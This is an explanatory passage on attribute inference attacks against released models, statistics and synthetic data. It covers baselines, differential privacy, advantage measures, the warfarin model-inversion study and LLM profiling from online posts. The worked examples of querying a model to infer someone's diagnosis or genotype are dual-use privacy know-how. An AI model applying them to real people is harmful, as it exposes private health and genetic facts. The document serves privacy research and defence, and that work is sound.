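# Attribute inference attacks on released models and statistics, and the baseline no defence can beat

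## What an attribute inference attack is

In an attribute inference attack, an attacker tries to work out a sensitive fact about a person (the "sensitive attribute"), such as a diagnosis, an ethnicity or a genetic marker. The attacker combines other facts about that person with a "release", which is something an organisation has derived from personal data and made available. A release may be a machine-learning model, the model's predictions, a table of statistics or a synthetic dataset (artificial records that imitate the real ones).

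*Robust Privacy* (2026) traces attribute inference attacks to a case involving a released model that predicted a patient's dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. An attacker who knew the predicted dose and some background facts about the patient could work backwards to the patient's genetic markers.

For an everyday example, suppose a hospital puts a calculator on its website that forecasts how many nights a patient will stay after a knee operation, based on the patient's age, weight, smoking habits and diabetes status. The hospital built it from the records of past patients. A man knows that a colleague is 52, roughly what she weighs, that she doesn't smoke, and that she spent six nights there after her knee operation. He fills in the form twice, and the forecast is six nights with the diabetes box ticked and three without. He concludes that she probably has diabetes, which she has never mentioned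 at work.

### The attack as a game

Privacy researchers define this precisely with a game, a format borrowed from cryptography. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2018) gives the version that *SoK: Let the Privacy Games Begin!* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022) later adopted in its survey of such games. A record z = (v, t, y) consists of the known parts v, the sensitive attribute t, and the label y, which is the quantity a model learns to predict. In the hospital example, v is age, weight and smoking, t is diabetes, and y is length of stay. A table of counts has no label, so y drops out. The game runs as follows.

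1. The data holder draws a dataset S of n records from a population.
2. The data holder runs an algorithm M on S and publishes the result, M(S). This is the release.
3. A referee tosses a fair coin to choose the target z. On heads the target is a random record from S, and on tails it is a fresh draw from the population.
4. The attacker receives the release and the known parts of the target, usually v and y. The attacker also knows how attributes are distributed in the population.
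5. The attacker names a value for the sensitive attribute and wins if it equals t.

The attacker's success is the probability of winning, averaged over the draw of the data, the choice of target and any randomness in the release or the attack. An attacker can have some success without the release, because general knowledge already makes some values of t more likely than others. The baseline is the highest success probability an attacker can reach this way. Yeom and colleagues use the coin toss for a different comparison, subtracting the attacker's success on people outside the data from the success on people in it. The difference is the member gap. In the hospital example the member gap may be close to zero, since the calculator would work about as well against a colleague who had the operation somewhere else.

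Salem and colleagues point out that a game with a randomly drawn target measures the average risk, while people with unusual records may face a much higher one. Some games measure the worst case by letting the attacker choose the target.

Authors also use the term "model inversion", but inconsistently. Yeom and colleagues apply it to the game above when the attacker knows everything about the target except t. Salem and colleagues report that others use it when the target comes from the general population rather than from S. *Robust Privacy* reserves the term for attacks that search for inputs resembling a model's typical training examples.

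### What the attacker may have

With query access, or black-box access, the attacker submits inputs to a model and reads the answers, as any customer of an online prediction service can. An answer may give a confidence score for every label (82% "will repay", 18% "will default") or only the top label, as with some spam filters. The operator can cap the number of queries. Some systems also explain each prediction, typically by scoring how much each part of the input mattered, and attackers can use these explanations too. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (2026) reviews experiments by Duddu and Boutet on four datasets, in which attackers inferred attributes such as race or sex better from the explanations alone than from the predictions alone.

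White-box access means having the model itself, including its weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who downloads a published model has this access, as does anyone who extracts a model from an app on their phone. Some attackers fall between black-box and white-box access because they know, for example, the model's architecture or which public model the developer started from.

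Attribute inference attacks can also target releases other than models. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, distinguish record-level releases, which are de-identified or blurred individual records, from aggregate releases, such as statistics and models. A census table that counts the residents of each block by age, sex and ethnicity is an aggregate release. Synthetic data looks like a list of people, though ideally no row belongs to a real person. The attack has the same form for each kind of release. In *SoK: Reconstruction Attacks on Synthetic Tabular Data* (2026), for example, the attacker takes the released table and the target's known columns and guesses the hidden columns.

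Attackers may also have their own data, such as a sample of records from the same population. The extreme case is the informed attacker, whom Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, define as someone who knows the release algorithm and every record in the data except the target's. They concede that this attacker is unrealistic, but use it because a defence that holds against it also holds against every weaker attacker.

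It is a severe test. If a firm publishes the exact total of 100 salaries, someone who knows 99 of them can find the last by subtraction. A model trained without randomness is also vulnerable. The attacker trains one copy with t = yes and another with t = no, then checks which matches the released model. If the attribute affects the model, the attacker always infers it correctly.

### Related attacks

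Four other attacks aim at the same kinds of release.

- In membership inference the attacker wants to know whether a person's record is in the data at all. If a clinic trained a model only on patients with a certain infection, finding out that a man's record was in the training data reveals that he had it.
- In reconstruction the attacker recovers a whole record. Balle and colleagues recovered individual training pictures from the weights of a small image classifier, using an attacker who already had all the other pictures.
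- In re-identification the attacker puts a name to a record in a dataset that has no names. A dataset might contain only one Colombian woman over 60 who speaks fluent Mandarin, an example from Kulynych and colleagues, and anyone who knows such a woman to be in the data has found her row.
- In property inference the attacker learns something about the dataset as a whole, such as the share of records that come from a minority group.

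One of these attacks can lead to another. An attacker who has re-identified a row can read the sensitive attribute from it. Yeom and colleagues proved that an attribute inference attack with a positive member gap also gives a membership attack. The attacker takes a complete record, hides t, runs the attribute attack, and answers "in the data" if the guess is correct.

The tie to reconstruction is closer still, because attribute inference is the reconstruction of one part of a record. Kulynych and colleagues, building on Balle's group, define a reconstruction attacker who outputs a complete guess ẑ and succeeds when

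ℓ(z, ẑ) ≤ γ.

The loss ℓ measures how far the guess is from the truth, and γ is the largest error that still counts as success. For photographs, ℓ might be the average difference between pixels. The loss can also depend only on the sensitive attribute t: ℓ(z, ẑ) = 0 if the two records agree on t, and 1 if they do not. With γ = 0, success means getting t right, which is the winning condition of the attribute game. An attribute attacker therefore counts as a reconstruction attacker under this loss and can fill in the rest of ẑ with any values.

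Any theorem that limits reconstruction for every choice of loss therefore also limits attribute inference, but a guarantee for one particular loss may not. For example, an attacker who recovers only a badly blurred portrait has failed as measured by pixel error, but the image may still show the person's skin colour.

### Differential privacy

The salary total shows why an exact release cannot protect anyone from an informed attacker. The standard remedy is differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006. It is a guarantee about the algorithm M, and data holders meet it by building randomness into M, usually as noise. Let S and S′ be two datasets that differ in one person's record. M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set E of possible releases,

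Pr[M(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(S′) ∈ E].

Changing one person's record can therefore raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. At ε = 0 the record has no effect on the release, and larger values of ε allow a larger effect. A common looser version, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, adds a very small number δ to the right-hand side.

A survey with coin flips illustrates ε. A researcher asks people whether they have ever driven while drunk. Each respondent tosses a coin out of sight and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and answer yes for heads and no for tails. Someone who has driven drunk answers yes with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, compared with 1/4 for someone who hasn't. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, and the ratio for the answer no is also 3. This ratio is e^ε, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

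A "yes" on the form is now weak evidence against the person who gave it, since a quarter of the innocent also answer yes. The researcher can still estimate the share of drunk drivers. If the true share is p, the expected share of yes answers is 1/4 + p/2, so a survey with 40% yes answers gives an estimate of p = 30%.

Other coins give other values of ε. If respondents give their true answer with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε), and the false one otherwise, the survey satisfies ε-differential privacy:

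| ε | Chance that a recorded answer is true |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 73.1% |
| 5 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 99.995% |

For a single survey answer, ε = 10 gives practically no protection, yet values of this size are in use. Kulynych and colleagues note that rules of thumb such as ε < 10 are common in deep learning, and they put the state-level data from the 2020 US census at ε = 10.6. But a census or a trained model combines many people's records, so we can't tell from the simple survey example how much protection remains in those cases.

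### Guessing from a person's own writing

Researchers also use the term "attribute inference" when a large language model infers someone's age, income or home town from their online posts. This case differs because no data holder computed a release from the target's record. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, stress that the model can work from clues in the text without having memorised anything about the author. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, call leaks from a model's training data "endogenous" and inferences from public traces "exogenous". Differential privacy in training addresses only the endogenous kind, because removing the author's record from the training data would leave the guess from the posts about as good as before. In the notation of the game, the posts belong to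 v, and the language model makes the attacker better at guessing t from v alone.

Such guesses are often right. On a set of synthetic comments, Yan and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, named the correct value 71.2% of the time, where random guessing would have scored about 13.5%. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) used the same model on the post histories of 208 real Reddit users and reached 84.6% for age and sex, counting an age as correct if it fell within the guessed range. A plain prompt containing the whole history reached 92.1%, although it failed for seven users whose histories were too long. Transcribed speech looks harder, at least on a related task. *SPARC* (Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues, 2026) had language models judge from podcast transcripts whether two speakers shared a sex, an accent group or an age group. The models beat chance on sex and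 accent but stayed near chance on age. Their lowest error rate for sex in different podcast episodes was 37.7%, against 50% for guessing.

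## How well an attacker can guess without the release

The man in the hospital example could have guessed whether his colleague has diabetes without opening the calculator. Suppose he knows that 15% of women of her age and weight have it. His best guess is that she doesn't, which would be right for 85% of such women. The calculator helps him only if it makes him right more often than that.

Every attribute has such a figure. Before seeing the release, the attacker gives each possible value a probability, using everything already known about the target. These probabilities are the attacker's prior. The best guess is the value with the highest prior probability, so for a single target

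baseline = maxₐ Pr[t = a].

Targets differ in their known parts v, and the best guess may change with v. Over a whole population the baseline is therefore the average

Σᵥ Pr[v] · maxₐ Pr[t = a | v].

Statisticians routinely make similar guesses when someone skips a survey question. They fill the gap using patterns in other people's answers, or copy the answer from a nearby record, as the US census does, and call this imputation. In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) therefore use the term "imputation adversary" for an attacker who has no release and picks the most likely value given v.

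### Guesses that are close enough

An exact match is too strict a test for some attributes. If the target is 49 years old, a guess of 50 is nearly as revealing as a guess of 49. In *Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, Guo, Sablayrolles and Sanjabi (2022) suggest sorting ages into ranges such as 40–49 and 50–59, although 49 and 50 still count as different answers.

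Balle and colleagues have a more flexible definition, which uses the loss ℓ from the reconstruction game. They write η for the largest error that still counts as success (γ in the notation above) and define

κ(η) = sup over z₀ of Pr[ℓ(Z, z₀) ≤ η].

Here Z is the target's record, drawn from the prior, and z₀ is a guess the attacker fixes in advance. The supremum, "sup", is the highest success probability such guesses can reach or come arbitrarily close to. Balle and colleagues call κ the "baseline error", although it is a probability of success. They also describe it as the success of the best "oblivious" attack, one that ignores the release. With the loss that checks only the sensitive attribute, κ(0) is the largest prior probability.

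The result depends on the prior, the loss and the threshold η. In the table below, the loss is the number of years between the guess and the true age, and all ages within the stated range are equally likely.

| What the attacker knows | Exact age (η = 0) | Within 5 years (η = 5) | Within 10 years (η = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target is 20 to 69 | 2% | 22% | 42% |
| The target is 50 to 54 | 20% | 100% | 100% |

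The baseline rises when better background knowledge concentrates the prior on fewer values, or when the threshold is looser. The loss determines which errors matter, since a blurred portrait can still show a person's skin colour. Balle and colleagues treat the choice of loss and threshold as a policy question. They want the two to mark the smallest leak that would cause the person significant harm.

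For an informed attacker, the prior also includes whatever the other records in the data reveal about the target. If one of those records belongs to the target's identical twin, the baseline for guessing a genetic marker is close to 100%.

### Why no defence can push the best attacker below the baseline

An attacker who has the release can ignore it and make the guess that looked best beforehand. The best attack therefore succeeds at least as often as the baseline.

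The same result follows from a formula. Let o stand for a possible release. After seeing o, the attacker revises the prior to the posterior probabilities Pr[t = a | o]. The best attack guesses the value with the highest posterior probability, and choosing at random among several guesses can't improve on it. Its success, averaged over possible releases, is

Σₒ Pr[o] · maxₐ Pr[t = a | o].

Now let a* be the value with the highest prior probability. For every o, the largest posterior probability is at least the posterior probability of a*. Hence

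Σₒ Pr[o] · maxₐ Pr[t = a | o] ≥ Σₒ Pr[o] · Pr[t = a* | o] = Pr[t = a*] = maxₐ Pr[t = a].

So the largest posterior probability is, on average, at least the largest prior probability. Replacing "the guess is right" with "the guess is within η of the truth" gives the proof for κ(η).

Researchers in quantitative information flow, which measures how much computer systems reveal about secrets, often state the result in terms of errors. In *Bayes Security*, Chatzikokolakis, Cherubin and colleagues (2020) write G for the error rate of the best guess from the prior and R* for that of the best guess from the output, and note that G ≥ R*. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Information-Flow Control via Protocol Composition* (2018) extends the idea to other measures of how exposed a secret is. It states that seeing an output never lowers such a measure on average if and only if the measure is convex. A measure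 is convex if its value for an average of several beliefs is never more than the average of its values for each belief. The largest probability is convex, and the prior is the average of the posteriors, so seeing the output cannot lower the attacker's average chance of guessing correctly.

No defence can reduce the best attacker's success rate below the baseline, however much noise the data holder adds. Publishing nothing doesn't lower that rate either, because the attacker can still make the baseline guess. If the attacker already knows the answer, the baseline is 100% and, as Guo and colleagues observe, a model can't improve on it. They connect this to a 2010 "no free lunch" result by Dwork and Naor, which rules out preventing every inference by an attacker with arbitrary prior knowledge.

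Publishing misleading figures could push an attacker below the baseline only if the attacker believed them. The attacker in the game knows how the data holder produces the release and can disregard it. Real attackers do sometimes fall below the baseline because they use a poor method or have mistaken beliefs about the population. Balle and colleagues advise designers to assume that the attacker has the correct prior, since an attacker with a wrong one can only do worse.

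### A release that leaves the attacker less certain

The floor applies to the average over releases, and a particular release may leave the attacker less sure than before. *The Asymptotic Behaviour of Information Leakage Metrics* (2024) uses measures that can be negative in that case.

For example, suppose 20% of people in the drunk-driving survey have driven drunk, and the attacker sees one person's recorded answer. Without that answer, the attacker's best guess is "no", which is right 80% of the time. People record a yes with probability 3/4 if they have driven drunk and 1/4 if they haven't, so 35% of all answers are yes.

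- After a yes, the probability that the person has driven drunk is 0.15 / 0.35, or 43%. The best guess is still "no", but it is now right only 57% of the time.
- After a no, the probability falls to 0.05 / 0.65, or 8%. The best guess is "no", and it is right 92% of the time.

The average success rate is 0.35 × 57% + 0.65 × 92%, which is again 80% if the inputs aren't rounded. The attacker guesses no better than before, because neither answer changes the best guess. The answer still carries information, since a yes raises the attacker's suspicion of that person from 20% to 43%. That could help an attacker who only needs grounds for suspicion, such as an insurer choosing whom to investigate.

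### What counts as a gain

Suppose a fifth of a hospital's patients fit a certain profile of age, weight and family history, and 70% of them have a particular condition. Among the other patients, 5% have it. Altogether 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 18% of patients have the condition. An attacker who knows whether each patient fits the profile can guess in several ways:

| Method | Share of guesses that are right |
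|---|---|
| Toss a fair coin | 50% |
| Guess "yes" at random for 18% of patients | 70.5% |
| Always guess "no" | 82% |
| Guess "yes" for patients who fit the profile, "no" for the rest | 90% |
| Use an attack on the release | 92% |

Guessing by profile is right for 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 90% of patients. Against this baseline, the attack on the release gains 2 percentage points. The reported gain would be 10 points if the attack were compared with always guessing "no", and 42 points if it were compared with a coin toss.

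Papers have used several of these comparisons. *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?* (2022) includes both random guessing and a "naive attack" that always guesses the most common value. The naive attack needs no model and is right 80% of the time for an attribute that splits 80 to 20. For reconstruction, Salem and colleagues give two alternatives, a random draw from the population and the best fixed guess. The random draw is a weak standard because always guessing "no" beats its 70.5% in the table by 11.5 points, so an attacker who did that and ignored the release would appear to have learned something from the release.

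In *Attaxonomy*, Cummings, Hod and colleagues (2024) treat the baseline as a second attacker that an evaluator can describe in the same terms as the real one. The simplest version changes only the "access to mechanism" entry in the description, setting it to "none". The baseline attacker must also know the profile if the real attacker does.

How much knowledge to assume an attacker has is a matter of judgement. Kulynych and colleagues illustrate this with HIV status and two kinds of attacker from the literature on medical data. A "marketer" targets nobody in particular and might guess from the prevalence of HIV in the population. A "journalist" can look up facts about a particular person and might guess from that person's demographics. In the hospital example, the marketer's baseline would be 82% and the journalist's 90%.

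Too low a baseline makes an experimental attack look more effective than it is. It also makes a release protected by differential privacy look safer than it is, because the guarantee limits the attacker's success to a level that rises with the baseline. Kulynych and colleagues warn against such "baseline gaming" and ask data holders to justify the baseline they use. The baseline is difficult to estimate for real people, so some researchers design experiments that don't require an estimate. In the game of *A Linear Reconstruction Approach for Attribute Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data* (2023), for instance, the referee gives the target a random value of the sensitive attribute, which nobody can predict from the known parts of the record.

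### Rare conditions

Accuracy is a poor measure of an attack when the condition being guessed is rare. If one person in 10,000 has the condition, an attacker who knows nothing else can guess "no" for everyone and be right 99.99% of the time without identifying anyone who has it.

In a city of a million people, 100 would have the condition. Suppose an attacker uses a release to list 200 residents, including 60 of the 100 patients. A person on the list has a 30% chance of having the condition, compared with 0.01% for a random resident. Yet the attack is slightly less accurate than guessing "no" for everyone, at 99.982% compared with 99.99%. It wrongly names 140 people and misses 40 patients, which makes 180 mistakes, whereas the baseline makes 100. To maximise accuracy, the attacker would have to name only people who were more likely than not to have the condition.

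Jayaraman and Evans object to average accuracy for this reason, and because people with the less common value of an attribute often face the highest risk. They propose a task called sensitive value inference instead. The attacker picks one value of interest, scores each candidate on how likely they are to have it, and names the highest scorers. They judge the result by its precision, the share of the named people who have the value. Counting the patients found would not be enough, because an attacker could find all of them by naming everyone in the city.

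The baseline for precision is the highest precision an attacker can expect without the release, from a list of the same length. Suppose 400 residents have a parent with the condition, and a tenth of them have it too. An attacker who knows their family histories can name 200 of them and expect 10% of those named to have it. The attack's 30% precision is then a gain of 20 percentage points. Comparing it with 0.01% would count what the attacker already knew from family history as a gain from the release.

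The proof of the floor also applies to lists of any given length, because the attacker can ignore the release and name the people who seemed most likely beforehand to have the attribute. A fair comparison between attacks with and without the release requires lists of equal length, since a longer list includes less likely people and usually has lower precision.

### Two quantities called advantage

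Many papers report an attack's "advantage", but they use the word for two different quantities:

gain over the baseline = Pr[right | target in the data] − baseline

member gap = Pr[right | target in the data] − Pr[right | target outside the data]

Kulynych and colleagues use the gain, while Yeom and colleagues' main definition is the member gap. The table shows how much the two measures can differ for the hospital's patients, for whom the baseline is 90%.

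| What the attacker does | Right, in the data | Right, outside the data | Gain | Member gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits traces of individual records in a model | 92% | 90% | 2 | 2 |
| Learns a pattern from the model that holds for all patients | 92% | 92% | 2 | 0 |
| Guesses by profile for people in the data, and gives the opposite answer for everyone else | 90% | 10% | 0 | 80 |

The attacker in the bottom row exploits a weakness of the member gap that Yeom and colleagues acknowledge. An attacker can deliberately guess badly for people who seem to be outside the data, which produces a large gap even though the attacker has learned nothing new about anyone's condition.

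To remove the incentive, Yeom and colleagues offer an alternative definition of advantage that compares the real attacker with a simulator, an imaginary attacker who never sees the model. The simulator has the target's known attributes and the population distribution, and always guesses the most probable value. The advantage is then the real attacker's success on people in the data minus the simulator's success on people from the population, which is the gain over the baseline.

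Yeom and colleagues decided against using this advantage in their analysis because a more accurate model can raise it in two ways. The model may have overfitted, meaning that it fits its training records better than new ones, or it may have learned a general trend. They attribute inferences from a general trend to patterns that already existed in the population, and they wanted to isolate the risk to people whose records the data holder had used. The member gap does this because the effect of a general trend cancels out. To the objection that an attacker could game the member gap, they reply that doing so requires being able to tell who is in the data, which is itself a privacy loss.

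The objection to the simulator depends on what the attacker knows. In the game, the attacker knows the population distribution exactly. A person outside the data didn't influence the release, so the release can't improve this attacker's guess about them. The attacker's success on people outside the data is therefore at most the baseline, and the gap between members and non-members is at least as large as the gain over the baseline. A general trend in the model may raise a crude attack's success to the baseline, but it can't raise any attack's success above it.

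The middle row of the table is possible only if the attacker learned a fact about the population from the model that they didn't already know, for example that the condition is common among people who take a certain drug. Real attackers often lack such facts, so Jayaraman and Evans compare success with and without the model, whether or not the target's record was in the training data. People disagree about whether learning a population pattern counts as a loss of privacy for the target.

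### Ratios and rescaled gains

Two points are a larger improvement when the attacker had little room to improve. Guo and colleagues and Salem and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

(success − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

The result is 0 for an attack that only matches the baseline and 1 for one that is always right. For the hospital attack it is 0.02 / 0.10 = 20%. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues instead use a ratio of error rates, (1 − success) / (1 − baseline), which here is 0.08 / 0.10 = 80%. The two figures add up to 1. Neither is defined when the baseline is 100%, because there is no error left to remove.

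Another option is to divide success by the baseline. *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011) calls this ratio multiplicative leakage and the plain difference additive leakage. For the hospital attack the ratio is 92 / 90, or about 1.02, and with a baseline of 90% it can't exceed 100 / 90, or about 1.11. The ratio is more useful for secrets that are hard to guess. In an example from *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Information-Flow Control via Protocol Composition*, watching a password checker raises an attacker's chance of guessing the password from 2⁻ⁿ to 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾. The ratio is 2 for any n, but the difference is only about one in a million when n = 20.

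All these measures depend on the prior, so a result for one population may not hold for another. In the drunk-driving survey, the attacker's gain was zero when 20% of people had driven drunk. If half had, the baseline would be 50%, the recorded answer would be right 75% of the time, and the gain would be 25 percentage points.

An analyst who doesn't know the true prior can look for the worst one. The ratio of success to baseline is highest when all values are equally likely. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues proved that their ratio of error rates is lowest, meaning the attacker's relative improvement is greatest, when the prior is split evenly between the two values that the output makes easiest to tell apart. The survey has only two values, and at an even split the error rate falls from 50% to 25%. Seeing one recorded answer can therefore at most halve the attacker's error rate, whatever the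 true share of drunk drivers.

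## Guessing an attribute from a trained model

The man who filled in the hospital's form twice used a crude version of model inversion, the attack that Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) used on a warfarin-dosing model in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*. He only compared each forecast with his colleague's actual stay. The full attack also accounts for how often the calculator is wrong and how uncommon diabetes is.

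### Trying every value

The attacker knows the target's other attributes v and the outcome y, and has black-box access to the model. The model's prediction is h(v, a) when the attacker enters a as the sensitive attribute. The attack has four steps.

1. Complete the target's record with each possible value a, and read off the prediction h(v, a).
2. Subtract each prediction from the known outcome y to get the error the model would have made if a were the true value.
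3. Work out how likely an error of that size is. Models often come with a published standard error, from which the attacker can draw a bell curve g of likely errors.
4. Multiply by the prior probability of a, and name the value with the largest product

Pr[t = a] · g(y − h(v, a)).

Suppose the hospital reports a standard error of 1.5 nights. The forecast with diabetes matches the colleague's six nights exactly. The forecast without it is three nights too low, which is two standard errors, and on a bell curve a miss of that size is 0.135 times as likely as a perfect match. With a prior of 15% for diabetes, the products are in proportion to

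diabetes: 0.15 × 1 = 0.150

no diabetes: 0.85 × 0.135 = 0.115.

The attacker guesses that she has diabetes, with a probability of 0.150 / 0.265, or 57%. If the standard error were two nights, a three-night miss would be less surprising, so the second product would rise to 0.276 and the attacker would guess that she doesn't have diabetes.

When other attributes are missing too, the attacker tries every combination of them and adds up the products for each value of t. Fredrikson and colleagues assume the attacker knows only how common each value is in the population and therefore treats the attributes as independent. Under that assumption, no attack with the same information makes fewer mistakes on average. Real attributes are rarely independent, though. If a genetic marker is more common in some ethnic groups than in others, an attacker who knows this can guess more accurately by replacing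 Pr[t = a] with Pr[t = a | v].

### The warfarin study

Warfarin prevents strokes by making blood less likely to clot, and the right dose can differ tenfold between patients. Too little leaves the patient at risk of a stroke, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding. Doctors usually start everyone on the same dose and adjust it over many clinic visits, so researchers have tried to predict each patient's eventual dose from the start.

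Much of the variation in warfarin dose is genetic. The gene VKORC1 affects how the body recycles vitamin K, which blood needs to clot, and CYP2C9 affects how the body processes the drug. Together with age and height, these two genes account for 54% of the variation. The International Warfarin Pharmacogenetics Consortium collected records from 21 sites in nine countries and built a linear regression model, which predicts the dose from a weighted sum of its inputs.

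Fredrikson and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to 2,644 of the consortium's patients and set aside another 853. The consortium's records are public and contain no names, so they served as a stand-in for confidential ones. The attacker knew the patient's stable dose. In one version the attacker also knew the patient's age group, race, height and weight, and in another the attacker knew everything on record except the two genotypes.

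Patients have one of three VKORC1 genotypes, which are almost equally common, so always guessing the most common one is right for 36% of patients. The attack was right for up to 58%. A classifier that Fredrikson and colleagues trained directly on the data to predict the genotype did only about 5 points better than the attack. For CYP2C9, 75% of patients have the most common of the six genotypes, and neither the attack nor the directly trained classifier was right more often than that.

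Fredrikson and colleagues next tested two differentially private methods at five values of ε from 0.25 to 100. One adds noise to the function that a regression minimises. The other adds noise to counts of patients with each combination of attributes, then builds a synthetic dataset from the counts. With the noisy regression at ε = 1, the attack on VKORC1 beat the 36% by only 5 points and was no more accurate for the training patients than for the others. From ε = 5 upwards it was again more accurate for the training patients, and at ε = 20 it worked nearly as well as on the ordinary model. The synthetic datasets leaked more. Attacks on them came close to 63% accuracy for VKORC1 and were more accurate for the training patients at every ε.

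To learn how the noise might affect patients, Fredrikson and colleagues simulated a clinical trial. They drew patients from the 853 they had kept aside and set each patient's starting dose in three ways: at the standard 10 mg a day, with the ordinary genetic model, and with a differentially private model. A physiological model then calculated each patient's clotting over 90 days, while a simulated clinic adjusted the dose by the rules of a real trial. The researchers used the clotting levels to estimate the risks of stroke, bleeding and death.

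At ε = 5 or below, the private models generally did worse than giving everyone the same starting dose, with up to 1.26 times the risk. They lowered the risks of stroke and death only at ε = 20 or more, where they gave little protection against the attack. "We couldn't strike a balance," Fredrikson said in the Wisconsin Institute for Discovery's *Researchers Search for New Ways to Balance Big Data and Privacy*. The study used methods available in 2014 on a few thousand records. The trade-off may be less severe elsewhere, since the same ε usually reduces accuracy less when the dataset is larger.

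### Patients outside the training data

The attack's 58% is an improvement over the 36% achieved by someone who knows nothing about the patient, but the attacker knew the patient's dose, age, race and weight.

Fredrikson and colleagues also ran the attack on the 853 patients whose records were not used to build the model. For VKORC1, it was 3 points less accurate on these patients than on the training patients, although they give the difference as 4 in their introduction. For CYP2C9, the difference was 1.5 points. So even for patients outside the training data, the attack on VKORC1 was about 19 points more accurate than always guessing the most common genotype.

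Francis and Wagner (2025), in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, argue that the held-out patients provide the better baseline. On their account, the improvement shrinks from 22 to 3 percentage points, and Fredrikson and colleagues "had drawn the wrong conclusion about the privacy risk". Both figures agree with the original results.

Francis and Wagner's further criticism, that the 2014 study failed to recognise the held-out patients as a baseline, is only partly fair. Fredrikson and colleagues described the difference between the two groups as a leak about the training patients specifically, and repeated the comparison over 100 splits of the data to check that it wasn't due to chance. But they emphasised the 22 points more. Fredrikson and Jha, who both worked on the 2014 study, later worked with Yeom on the paper that defined the member gap.

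The 3 points are the attack's member gap, which limits the gain over the baseline for an attacker who knows the population distribution exactly. The other 19 points come from a relationship between dose and genotype that holds for warfarin patients in general. An attacker could have learned it from other patients' records or, without those records, from the model.

Differential privacy limits the effect of any one patient's record, so its guarantee applies to the 3 points. In the privacy test at ε = 1, the attack also lost most of the other 19 points, because the noise had spoiled the relationship between genotype and dose that the model was meant to learn. This is also why the simulated patients came to harm.

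### Overfitting and influence

Yeom and colleagues derived a formula for the attack's member gap in a simple case. The sensitive attribute has two equally likely values, and changing it shifts the model's prediction by a fixed amount τ, which they call the attribute's influence. The model's errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviation σᵢₙ for people in the training data and σₒᵤₜ for everyone else. If the model overfits, σₒᵤₜ is larger than σᵢₙ.

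With equal priors, the attacker simply picks the value whose prediction lies closer to the true outcome. The two predictions are τ apart, so the guess is right whenever the model's error is smaller than τ/2. A larger error pushes the outcome towards the wrong prediction half the time, and away from it the other half, which does no harm. If p is the probability of an error smaller than τ/2, the attacker's success is

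p + (1 − p)/2 = 1/2 + p/2.

For a bell curve with standard deviation σ, p = erf(τ / (2√2 σ)), where erf is the error function found in any statistics package. Subtracting the success on outsiders from the success on members gives

member gap = ½ · [erf(τ / (2√2 σᵢₙ)) − erf(τ / (2√2 σₒᵤₜ))].

Suppose half of a hospital's patients have diabetes, which adds two nights to the forecast (τ = 2). The standard deviation of the errors is one night for patients in the training data (σᵢₙ = 1) and two nights for other patients (σₒᵤₜ = 2).

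- For a patient in the data, the guess is safe if the error is within one standard deviation, which has a probability of 68.3%. The attack is right 84.1% of the time.
- For anyone else, the error must be within half a standard deviation, which has a probability of 38.3%. The attack is right 69.1% of the time.

An attacker who trained an equivalent model on other people's records would be right about 69% of the time, because the target would be an outsider to that model. The baseline for an attacker with full knowledge of the population is therefore at least 69%, and the hospital's model adds at most the member gap of 15 points. Comparing the attack with a coin toss would overstate the gain as 34 points.

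The next table keeps the two error sizes fixed and changes only the influence.

| Influence τ (nights) | Right, in the data | Right, outside the data | Member gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 69.1% | 59.9% | 9.3 |
| 2 | 84.1% | 69.1% | 15.0 |
| 3 | 93.3% | 77.3% | 16.0 |
| 4 | 97.7% | 84.1% | 13.6 |
| 8 | 99.997% | 97.7% | 2.3 |

If diabetes has no effect on the forecast, the forecast can't help the attacker guess whether a patient has it. As the effect grows, the attack improves for patients both in and outside the training data, but the gap between the two groups peaks at about 16 points and then shrinks. At τ = 8, anyone who knows how diabetes affects hospital stays can tell from the length of a stay whether a patient has it, and being in the training data makes hardly any difference.

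Overfitting, in contrast, creates a gap between members and outsiders. With τ = 2 and σᵢₙ = 1, there is no gap if the model is equally accurate for both groups. The gap is 15 points at σₒᵤₜ = 2 and 24 at σₒᵤₜ = 4. It approaches its maximum of 50 points as the model comes to fit its training data perfectly and becomes useless for outsiders. A large gap therefore requires a model that overfits and an attribute whose influence is large compared with the model's errors on members but not with its errors on outsiders.

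The warfarin results are consistent with this. A linear model with few inputs and 2,644 patients is unlikely to overfit much, so a gap of 3 points is unsurprising. Yeom and colleagues later trained their own models on 4,819 patients from the same consortium and varied the amount of overfitting. The member gap for the two genes grew as overfitting increased.

The same attack failed on film ratings from Netflix, where the target attribute was whether a user had rated a particular film. The model predicted the rating of one title from users' records for 17,769 others, so most single films probably had little influence on its prediction. But Yeom and colleagues couldn't test this part of the formula on those data, because they couldn't vary influence and overfitting separately.

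### Classifiers and their error tables

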